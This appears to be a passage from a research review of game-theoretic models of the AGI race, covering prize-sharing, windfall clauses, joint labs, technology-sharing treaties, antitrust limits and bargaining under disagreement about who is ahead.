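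Even so, such a payment can be worth making in the subversion case. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning, *C* is 2 and the winner takes everything. Without a deal, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.57 and the laggard 0.18. If they agree that the winner will give the loser a fifth of the prize, the laggard becomes just willing to pause. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.74 and the laggard's to 0.26, so both gain even if neither is risk-averse.

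*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes similar behaviour between two firms that can change speed at any time. The follower always races. The leader runs to a chosen distance beyond what current safety work can handle, then pauses until either safety work or its rival catches up. If the firms are level, both pause unless they are already too far beyond that point.

### How large a share stops a rush

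Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much less hopeful that fear of disaster will slow anyone down. Two players are close to deploying AGI, which is worth *V* if it is safe. Deployment costs *I*. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise it costs each player *D*. The player that deploys second, the follower, gets a share *S* of the value. The two payoffs are:

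First to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better once *V* exceeds

*I*/((1 − 2*S*)π)

The severity of the disaster doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect whether deployment is worth doing at all. Suppose *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and there is a 90% chance that the system is safe. With no sharing, each player would rather go first once the prize is worth 11, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth at least 122. Tan calls the gap between these figures the "suicide region". Doubling *D* would raise the second figure to 233 and leave the first at 11.

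| Follower's share | Prize at which rushing starts | Prize at which deployment breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 122 |
| 20% | 19 | 153 |
| 25% | 22 | 163 |
| 40% | 56 | 204 |
| 47.6% | 233 | 233 |
| 50% | Never | 244 |

A share of 25% only doubles the threshold for rushing, while 40% multiplies it by five. As the share approaches one half, the threshold goes to infinity, because coming first no longer brings a larger prize. Each player then deploys only if doing so is worthwhile in itself. The suicide region disappears when the share reaches (1 − π)*D*/(*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*), which is close to one half whenever the expected loss from disaster is much larger than the investment.

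*S* is the reward for coming second, whoever that is, and shares under the proportional rule don't depend on who comes first. If both parties trust the agreement, a fixed 80–20 division therefore removes the motive to rush as completely as an even one. A contract that gives 80% to the winner and 20% to the loser is easy to confuse with this one, but it would raise the threshold by only two-thirds. For the fixed division to work, the parties would also have to share the cost of deployment, or each would wait for the other to pay it.

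Tan's claim that the size of the disaster doesn't matter seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, for whom it matters most. Tan attributes a similar disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing, since their countries decide whether to start racing, whereas his players are already racing. In all three models, though, the importance of the disaster's size depends on whether one side's restraint makes disaster less likely. In Tan's model it does not, because the rival will deploy an equally dangerous system. His comparison leaves out the possibility that both sides wait another year, even though he assumes that safety improves with time. His result is therefore most convincing for the last stage of a close race, when neither side expects the other to hold back.

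In Tan's analysis, monitoring can reduce or increase the risk of disaster, depending on the stage of the race. Early on, proof that the rival is far from deployment lets a player take its time. Near the end, a trailing player that sees the leader about to deploy may release an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with prize-sharing, such as a windfall clause, which is a promise to share exceptional profits.

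### Why the laggard may have to pay the leader

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is harder to keep in a pause. The leader, though, may be harder to bring into an agreement. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a treaty that AI chips would help enforce. A processor on each chip could prove how the chip has behaved and limit what it does next.

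They set the value of the treaty at 1 for each side. Winning the race is worth *U*, and both losing and disaster are worth 0. A party gains by joining if

*U* × (1 − chance of disaster) × (win probability) < 1

As an example, Aarne and Petrie suppose that *U* is at most 1.5 and the chance of disaster is at least 10%. At exactly 1.5 and 10%, a party joins if its win probability is below 74%. They say that a leader with an 80% chance of winning may still join on plausible assumptions, but it would not join at these values, because it values the race at 1.08. With *U* still at 1.5, it would join if the chance of disaster were above about 17%.

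| Leader's win probability | Chance of disaster needed if *U* = 1.5 | Chance of disaster needed if *U* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 17% |
| 80% | 17% | 38% |
| 90% | 26% | 44% |
| 95% | 30% | 47% |

These figures assume a treaty that treats the two sides equally. If the leader isn't interested, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could offer concessions to make the treaty worth more to the leader. In the example, the leader needs only another 0.08. The laggard values the race at 0.27, so it could give up far more than that and still prefer the treaty. If each concession took from the laggard exactly what it gave the leader, both sides would prefer any terms that gave the leader between 1.08 and 1.73 of the total value of 2. That range includes 1.6, the leader's share if the value were divided in line with the odds of winning.

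Which side is conceding depends on the baseline. An 80–20 division is a large concession by the laggard compared with an equal treaty, but a victorious leader gives up a fifth of its prize if the alternative was a winner-take-all race. Negotiators could argue for a long time about which baseline is the natural one, even if they agree on the division.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that it is unrealistic to treat defeat as equal to catastrophe, since a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is better than catastrophe, racing is more attractive than the table implies, and the leader will ask for more in a deal.

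### Racing at an expected loss

Firms may race even when they would be better off if nobody built AGI. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

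Suppose two equal firms face a 20% chance of a disaster in which each would lose five times the value of the prize. If both race, each expects to lose 0.6 times the prize's value. If one drops out, the other wins for certain and the danger stays the same, so the firm that dropped out expects to lose the prize's full value. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did.

These firms would accept any division of a safely won prize, even one that gave them nothing. That should make agreement easy, but the odds of winning are no longer a good guide to the terms. At 80 to 20, the leader expects to lose 0.36 of a prize by racing and the laggard 0.84, so either could in theory end up with everything. The bargaining procedure and ideas of fairness would decide the shares, and a firm that threatened to race would expect to harm itself by doing so.

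Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes help everyone by credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals respond by slowing down too. This is the opposite of subversion, in which the laggard exploits the leader's caution. In their model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. This is a reason to be careful about offering computing power as compensation.

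### How much depends on the assumed risk

The thresholds depend on the estimate of the danger, though the general result that sharing reduces the incentive to rush does not. Roussel and colleagues' 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers that measure different things. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers in one large survey gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. If racing gave the same boost in speed but carried only a 5% risk, the laggard's threshold at 80 to 20 would rise from 3.14 to 11.4, and the leader's from 0.04 to 2.1.

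How bad a disaster would be is at least as uncertain as how likely it is. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a forum post, considers an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence. A side that breaks the agreement is sure to win, but its AI may then escape control. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, breaking the agreement stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If a disaster is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. The threshold doesn't depend on the odds of winning an open race or the harm from losing one, although a favoured side may still prefer an open race to the agreement when the danger is low.

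The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. This would be true only for a decision-maker who thinks winning would be at least as good as disaster would be bad. Some might think so because, as a commenter on the post pointed out, building superintelligence quickly could mean living almost forever instead of dying of old age, at least for the person deciding.

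Beliefs about whose system is safer may be the most serious difficulty. In Tan's model, suppose a player thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 85%. The disaster terms no longer cancel, and with no sharing, the advantage of deploying first becomes

π_self *V* − *I* + *D*(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". With the same costs as before, it is worth 50, five times the cost of deployment, so this player would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. The player becomes more eager to deploy as the possible disaster gets worse. Tan expects a limited AI accident to speed up such a player, because it would make a rival's mistake seem more frightening. He finds this way of thinking in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

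Prize-sharing does little to restrain a player who rushes because it thinks its own system is safer. If the prize is worth 100 and the two sides divide it equally, that player still gains 42.5 by going first. But if only one side has this belief, the two may be able to trade. The confident side could accept a smaller share in return for the right to deploy first, and a rival who considers both systems equally safe loses nothing by agreeing. If both sides think their own system is safer, neither will give up that right for a larger share, and they would need to agree on safety tests before they could usefully discuss shares.

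## Ways of paying the side less likely to win

A leader that agrees to pay the laggard has to decide when. If it pays before the race is over, the laggard may spend the payment on racing. If it pays afterwards, the laggard has to trust a winner that may no longer have any reason to pay. Proposals also differ in what the laggard would have to do in return, from being a little more cautious to leaving the race altogether.

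### Sharing older discoveries

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a deal in which the leader shares some of its technology and the laggard stays out of the race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they aren't building weapons.

In the model, two states accumulate knowledge of AI over an unlimited number of periods. Research reduces a state's payoff by 1 per period and gives it a fixed chance of making a discovery. Each discovery at the frontier has a small chance of producing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Research also sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. The leader earns the full value of knowledge that only it has, but each state earns half the value of knowledge that both have, so sharing knowledge halves what the leader earns from it.

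Under the deal, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives the laggard one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between the two states stays constant. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets new technology without paying to develop it, and both suffer fewer accidents. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently.

The leader shares nothing once it reaches transformative AI, so the laggard gives up its chance of winning in return for benefits it receives before then. This is almost the opposite of insurance against losing. The laggard will agree only if those benefits are large and its chance of winning is small.

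In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the winner gains 1 per period for ever and the loser loses 4. Each discovery has a 10% chance of ending the race. They measure the leader's advantage in discoveries, but their figures also imply each side's odds of winning if both race.

| Leader's advantage | Odds if both race | Leader willing to share? | Laggard willing to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 65–35 | Yes | No |
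| 2 discoveries | 76–24 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | 83–17 | No | Yes |

The deal works only when the leader is two discoveries ahead, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect". It occurs when near-term AI is so valuable that a laggard would keep doing research even with almost no hope of winning. If near-term AI is worth less, a large enough lead prevents a race, either because the laggard gives up or because the leader shares technology to prevent the laggard from causing accidents. If it is worth too much, the deal fails whatever the size of the lead. Commercial AI is already very valuable, so the case in which a large enough lead prevents a race probably doesn't apply.

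Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. If the penalty for losing is only 1 per period in the same example, the laggard would stop at any distance, but the leader would never share because it has too little to fear from a race.

Stafford and Trager also explain why money may not work as well as sharing technology. A laggard that receives a lump sum can keep racing. With regular payments, the laggard falls further behind while it isn't doing research, and the leader will stop paying once the laggard is no longer a threat. A laggard that foresees this will start racing just before that point, so the leader will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier payment, so the deal fails. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

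In other cases, only money works. Offering technology is better than offering money when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off. AI discoveries are coming quickly today, but it is much less certain that transformative AI is a long way off.

The deal doesn't need perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager find that a laggard able to do research in secret sometimes still prefers to comply, because research is expensive and an accident would expose the secret work. In their version where the leader can hide its discoveries, it has to share them one at a time on a fixed schedule, and the deal can collapse through bad luck if the leader has nothing new to share when a discovery is due.

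### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager cite the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States without such weapons objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots, and several of them could have built a bomb within a few years. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them.

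It is hard to know how much of this success came from offering civilian nuclear help. Alliances also protected many states that might otherwise have wanted a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite the historian Swango, who denies that the treaty was a trade, partly because the United States also shared nuclear technology with countries that hadn't joined. They also cite studies finding that countries receiving civilian help became more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these studies found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India's nuclear test in 1974, most major suppliers required recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, which persuaded some countries to sign.

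The treaty also differs from an AI deal in timing. The leaders already had the bomb, but they still had reason to compensate other states, which could build one later. An AI race winner that gained a decisive strategic advantage might have no such reason.

### Sharing access or money

The leader can share technology without teaching the laggard how to build it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes between sharing the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money those systems earn. Chips and training methods help a laggard most in the race. Access through an API, a connection that lets customers use a model running on the developer's computers, helps much less, and the developer can withdraw that access at any time. Money is the most flexible of the three, but a laggard can use it to buy chips.

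Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise to share benefits could reduce racing by leaving the loser better off. They also warn that sharing technology can increase racing, because a laggard that was too far behind to try might join in once the technology brings it closer.

Most work on international benefit sharing concerns countries that aren't in the race. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, discusses sharing resources and technology to bring such countries into an agreement. It also describes a plan to certify countries that follow international standards and restrict their trade in AI products with countries that aren't certified. The sums so far are small. Dennis and colleagues mention a US-led partnership that pledged $100 million for AI in developing countries.

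They say much less about payments between the leading rivals. They suggest that a dominant United States might offer a competitor limited, conditional benefits to reassure it about its basic economic and security interests, but they expect this to be politically harder and riskier. This proposal resembles the modest deal discussed earlier, in which the winner guarantees the loser a decent minimum.

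### A pledge of windfall profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, in which AI companies would promise in advance to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits to good causes. The clause does not pay the loser directly, but it reduces what a company gains by beating its rival.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader cuts safety to stay ahead. Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner pledges, and let *v* be the value a company places on a donated unit, compared with one it keeps. With a lead of Δ and enmity *e*, the leader's safety is

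Δ(1 − *t* + *tv*) / (*e*(1 − *t*))

up to a maximum of 1. In the earlier example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 gave a safety level of only 0.2. If companies value a donated unit half as much as one they keep, a pledge of 89% makes the leader completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.56, and its rival's rises from 0 to about 0.44.

Paying the loser 44% directly, as described earlier, would give the companies the same payoffs. The donation has to be twice as large because each company values it at half its worth. If they place no value on the good causes (*v* = 0), the pledge costs the winner money without affecting safety. A windfall clause therefore works only if companies are at least somewhat altruistic or benefit from the donations in some other way. In this example, the leader has to value a donated unit at least a sixth as much as a unit it keeps.

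Bova and colleagues also consider companies that sign before they know who is ahead. In their main example, two companies have an enmity of 0.5, and their capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is about 23%. If both pledge the entire prize, the danger disappears, and both are better off as long as they value a dollar donated at least roughly 60% as much as a dollar kept. Companies gain more from signing when there are more competitors or greater enmity, since the race they avoid would be more dangerous.

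In this model, a company that is far enough ahead has no reason to cut corners even without a clause, so a clause only reduces its profits. Signing early avoids this problem because nobody yet knows who will have such a lead. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should bind only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up profits while its rivals keep theirs. They find that a company that signed early would usually still prefer the clause to none after learning its position, although the leader would like to weaken it. This finding concerns the period before the race ends, after which the winner no longer needs its rivals' restraint.

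OpenAI came close to adopting a windfall clause. As Dennis and colleagues describe, it originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025, reports suggested that it planned to drop this arrangement to attract investors, and no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to distribute profits above a threshold. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, can weigh the public good against its shareholders' interests, but that status doesn't require it to give profits away.

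### A jointly owned project

Another option is to make the laggard a part-owner of whatever wins. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one to form "OpenSeek", named after OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would direct their AI investments into the joint lab, which would train one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions.

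Goldstein and Salib note that one country can use a model without leaving less of it for the other, so in principle the leader could end the race at any time by giving the laggard a copy. But a promise to share isn't credible, because the leader could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. They therefore propose a joint lab that would be the best in the world, with the most talented researchers and the most computing power, so that neither country could do better alone.

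Two countries can each have a copy of the same model, but they have to divide computing power. A country with 10,000 times less computing power could run 10,000 times fewer copies of the model, so Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to split the computing power used to run models about equally. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the US share of global AI computing power at about 75% and China's at 15%. If the two pooled their current computing power and divided it evenly, the United States would make a large concession, giving up 40% of its own, and China's would triple. If these shares are a rough guide to the odds, the United States has an 83% chance of winning. At those odds, it would accept an even split with logarithmic utility but not with square-root utility.

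A joint lab also strengthens the laggard from the first day, because the laggard's researchers learn what the leader's researchers know and keep that knowledge if the project breaks up. Goldstein and Salib see this sharing as an advantage, since both countries are supposed to advance together. But a leader that doubts the project will last has a good reason not to start it. US policy on chips is moving in the other direction.

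Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project that is much more favourable to the leader. It is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States and eight allies, including the countries that make essential chip equipment. Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project, and would own it in these proportions:

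| Owner | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other founding members | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Available for other countries and companies to buy | 23% |

Votes would be proportional to ownership, so the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

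Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to accept China as a founder, but China could still buy shares. It could also qualify as a country in good standing by agreeing to stop training frontier models. It would then receive cheap but restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, a commitment that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a free share of the project. Half of the 10% set aside for such countries would be divided equally among them, and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, China's free share would be about 0.9% of the project.

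Even a very small share could be enough for the laggard. Forethought's earlier model implies that a laggard with a 20% chance of winning should accept anything above 0.06% of the prize. With square-root utility, the figure is 4%, so China would have to buy about another 3% or place a high value on the other benefits. With an 80% chance of winning and square-root utility, the United States would want 64% of the prize, so 52% would not be enough. Forethought expects other benefits to make up the difference, such as shared costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. It also lists threats that allies could make, including withholding the machines needed to make advanced chips.

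Another threat is to build a rival project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized powers could produce frontier models by pooling their resources. Even if they never caught up with the leader, a credible joint programme would improve their prospects without a deal, so they could demand better terms.

Two companies could reach the same result as a joint project by exchanging shares. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning, and it gives the laggard 20% of its shares in return for 80% of the laggard's. The leader's original owners then hold 80% of both companies, and the laggard's hold 20% of both. The owners divide the prize 80/20 whichever company wins, so neither group gains by having its original company come first. Each company's managers might still want to win, and an owner could sell its new shares to pay for more chips unless the agreement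 prevented it.

### A broker that taxes speed

In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes that AI labs share resources through a broker. (A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others.) The broker would find labs with complementary computing power, data or research results, arrange an exchange between them and charge a fee. The fee would pay for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

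Kapelko assumes that each exchange creates extra value and that the two labs divide it equally. Suppose the leader is worth 80, the laggard is worth 20 and an exchange adds 10 in total. Before the fee, each gains 5, which raises the leader's value by about 6% and the laggard's by 25%. The exchange compensates the laggard by making it more able to compete, and doesn't require it to slow down in return. Without the fee, the exchange would make the race more dangerous, because both labs would be ready to deploy sooner and have less time for safety research.

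Labs would use the broker only if its fee was smaller than both the gain from the exchange and the cost of arranging one themselves. Kapelko expects the gain to exceed any reasonable fee by a wide margin, but the formula for the fee doesn't guarantee this. If the broker's running costs are negligible, Kapelko's equations imply that two labs will pay only if

average value of the two labs > (λ/μ) × expected loss from disaster

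where λ is the rate at which safety research progresses and μ is the rate at which the labs' value grows. The size of the gain from cooperating cancels out, because a more productive exchange also speeds up the race more and incurs a larger fee.

Kapelko builds on Tan's model. In the earlier example from that model, the expected loss from disaster was 100, and the suicide region ran from 19 to 153 when the follower got a 20% share. If λ and μ are equal, labs worth less than 100 would not pay the fee. If λ is twice μ, the threshold is 200, so no lab in the suicide region would pay. The broker could charge less, but then the fee would not cover the harm.

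Kapelko proves that if enough labs take part, the research fund eventually eliminates the suicide region. With the same figures, research would have to reduce the chance of disaster from 10% to about 0.3%. The proof assumes that the research improves safety but adds little to capabilities. If it adds too much, more deals make the race worse, however well the broker works. Labs could also use the broker once and then deal with each other directly. Kapelko proposes excluding labs that do this from later exchanges, which would deter them only if they expected those exchanges to be valuable.

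### Stepping aside

In OpenAI's 2018 charter, the side that is behind makes a much more generous concession. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

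OpenAI's charter mentions no payment for stepping aside. The agreements could include one, but the promise to step aside doesn't depend on it. OpenAI would get a safer race and see its mission fulfilled, which the charter says can happen through someone else's work.

Whether the laggard should step aside without payment depends on how much it values a rival's success. Suppose it has a 20% chance of winning if no disaster occurs, racing carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing, and stepping aside removes that danger. A risk-neutral laggard should then step aside for free only if it values a safe victory by its rival at more than about 64% of its own. If the chance of disaster is 30%, the threshold falls to about 32%. A company that cares only about its own profits should never step aside for free.

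The trigger is also imprecise. It concerns the rival's chance of building AGI within two years, not its chance of doing so before OpenAI. A rival could have a 60% chance of success in that time while OpenAI had a 90% chance. The charter does require the rival to be close to succeeding first, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether the rival met that condition or was safety-conscious enough to deserve help.

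The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which the company published in April, doesn't repeat the promise. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects periods when the company will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could involve a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving up its own project. The principles also oppose concentrating power in a few companies, which fits poorly with helping one rival finish first. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a broader shift away from the charter's focus on AGI and long-term risks. It is unclear whether OpenAI still considers itself bound by the promise.

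### Deals between competitors and the law

A contract between two American companies that includes a promise to stop competing could raise antitrust problems. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against anti-competitive agreements, bans agreements "in restraint of trade", according to a March 2026 article in Lawfare. Courts treat some of these agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

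If a leader pays a laggard to stay out of the race, a court could easily see this as dividing a market. A swap of shares that gave both companies the same owners would probably look like a merger. A windfall pledge seems safer because a company can make it on its own. But Bova and colleagues' version takes effect only when all competitors sign, so it looks more like an agreement between them.

Even a joint pause without payment raises doubts under antitrust law. In a later Lawfare article, the same writer quotes a leading AI company as saying it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. The writer considers such a pause the clearest example of how uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage cooperation on safety.

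*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on what safety coordination the law allows. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information about attempts to copy their models, but according to the International Center for Law & Economics, which cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report, they are unsure how much they may lawfully share. Dividing future profits would go far beyond sharing this information.

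US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and did not replace them. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for public comments on new ones in February 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC and DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). The FTC's list of possible subjects includes information sharing and conditional dealing with competitors. The Justice Department's antitrust chief, Assefi, says in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* that the department monitors collaboration in AI and is open to "creative solutions", but must still crack down on unlawful agreements.

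A treaty between governments wouldn't face the same obstacle, and Congress could exempt certain deals between companies. The exemption would have to distinguish payments that make the race safer from payments that only protect the two companies' profits. This could be difficult, because both involve competitors agreeing to compete less.

### Paying early or late

The table compares the forms of payment by when the recipient benefits and whether the payment makes it a stronger racer.

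| Form | When the recipient benefits | What it gives up | Effect on its ability to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older discoveries | Before the race is decided | Its own research towards the breakthrough | Keeps the gap constant |
| API access | Before, and possibly after | Depends on the deal | Small, and the leader can withdraw access |
| Cash | Usually before | Depends on the deal | Large if it buys chips |
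| Windfall clause | After | The same pledge as its rivals | None |
| Joint US–China lab | Throughout | Separate frontier development | Large |
| Shares in an Intelsat-style project | Mostly after, with some access before | Training its own frontier models | Small |
| Brokered exchange | Before | A fee | Raises both sides, the laggard proportionally more |
| Stepping aside | No stated payment | Competing at all | None, and the leader becomes stronger |

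An early payment gives the laggard something that doesn't depend on the winner's good faith, but it can give the laggard a reason to reopen negotiations. Suppose both sides have square-root utility and the leader hands over technology that raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. The smallest share the leader would accept instead of racing falls from 64% of the prize to 49%. The laggard could now demand an even split, which the leader would have refused before the transfer.

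Stafford and Trager's deal avoids this by paying in discoveries too old to change the odds. An agreement could also split the payment into many small instalments, so that neither side gains much by taking one and then breaking the deal. But if AI progresses quickly, even a few months' worth of technology could be a large instalment.

Late payments don't change the odds of winning, but they expose the laggard to a much larger loss if the winner refuses to pay. Shares in the leading company fall between early and late payments, because the laggard holds them from the start but most of their value arrives later. A laggard that can sell some shares before the race ends relies less on the winner keeping its promise, but the leader will want to limit such sales because the laggard could spend the money on chips.

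## When the parties disagree about who is ahead

Under the proportional rule, each side's share depends on odds that both sides accept. But if two developers each put their own chance of winning at 70%, each would claim 70% of the prize, and the claims would add up to 140%.

If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, a deal may still be possible, depending on how much the parties dislike risk. With linear utility and a prize of 10,000 units, each side values the race at 7,000 units, so no fixed division satisfies both. With the logarithmic utility of Forethought's model, each side needs only about 631 units, which leaves 8,738 to divide, and a deal is possible unless both sides put their chances above about 92.5%. With square-root utility, each side needs 4,900 units, so only a nearly even split satisfies both, and no deal is possible if both put their chances above about 71%.

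Even where a deal exists, the parties can no longer use the proportional rule to find it, because their claimed chances of winning add up to more than 100%. They could scale down both claims until they total 100%, which gives an even split if each claims 70%. But then each side gains by overstating its chances. If one claims 90% instead of 70%, its share rises from 50% to 56%.

Disagreement can also make a deal easier when both sides are pessimistic. If each side thought it had only a 40% chance of winning, even risk-neutral parties would settle for 40% of the prize each, leaving a fifth to divide between them.

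A shared danger of disaster can offset some excess optimism. Suppose both sides have linear utility, each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning if no disaster occurs, and a deal would remove the danger. A deal becomes possible once both put the chance of disaster above about 29%. If a disaster would also inflict a loss on each side equal to the value of the prize, the threshold falls to about 12%.

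### Secrets, and reasons to keep them

Fearon argues that only private information can explain why two fully rational governments would both expect to win a war. He follows Harsanyi in holding that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, and he cites the mathematician Robert Aumann's result that rational parties cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" about the odds. Governments that are not fully rational might also disagree because emotion biases their estimates, or because war is complicated and their analysts reach different conclusions. On Fearon's view, a rational developer that finds its rival equally confident should wonder what the rival knows and revise its own estimate.

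Real governments probably fall well short of this standard. AI Prospects' *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, laboratory scientists and political leaders within a single government understand uncertainty differently. Some disagreement about AI would therefore remain even if both sides shared everything they knew.

The parties have strong reasons not to share what they know about their own progress. A party that seems stronger can demand better terms, so claims of strength are hard to believe. If a leader offered more to any laggard that announced a secret breakthrough, every laggard would announce one. Actions are more convincing if a weaker party would lose too much by taking them. Releasing a model is fairly convincing evidence because outsiders can test it, but they can't learn much from it about what the developer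 has kept back.

A party can also lose its advantage by proving that it has one. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russia's forces than Russia had about Japan's. According to Fearon, Japan might have won concessions by correcting Russia's estimate, but the Russians had no reason to take Japan's word for it, and revealing its war plan would have made winning harder. An AI developer with a better training method has a similar problem, because a rival that is shown the method could copy it.

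Agreement about the odds doesn't guarantee a deal either, because each party's attitude to risk is also private. Suppose both sides accept odds of 80 to 20, the prize is 100 units, and the leader makes a final offer. A risk-averse laggard with square-root utility would accept just over 4 units, while a risk-neutral one would hold out for 20. If the leader also has square-root utility and thinks the laggard is at least 53% likely to be risk-averse, its best offer is the low one, even though the chance of rejection could be as high as 47%.

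Private information can cause bargaining to fail, but it does not always do so. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke, 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument to a race for superintelligence. It argues that secrecy can cause pre-emptive war, but is a less important cause than the parties' inability to commit to an agreement.

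### When openness makes a race more dangerous

If secrecy prevents deals, the obvious remedy is for both sides to reveal what they can do. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, show that this can backfire. They extend Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the team with the higher performance (its capability minus its safety level) always wins. In the extended model, luck matters too. If two states have performance *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

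*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂))

where *e* is the mathematical constant and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. When *m* is low, the result is close to a coin toss. When it is very high, the smallest advantage settles the race.

If two states are equally capable, both know it, and each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, then each state's safety level in the model is 2/*m*, up to a maximum of 1.

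| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning with a performance advantage of 0.1 | Safety level of equal rivals who know they are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 |
| 5 | 62% | 0.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 |

States that discover a wide gap in capability compete less, because cutting corners would change little, while states that discover they are close cut corners drastically. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when the race is less decisive. They also find that a race in which states don't know even their own capability is never more dangerous than one in which each state knows only its own.

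In the extreme case where luck plays no part, the risk of disaster depends heavily on what the states know. With capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 3 and the same hostility as before, the formulas give a risk of zero if nobody knows any capability, about 15% if each state knows only its own, and about 30% if both are public.

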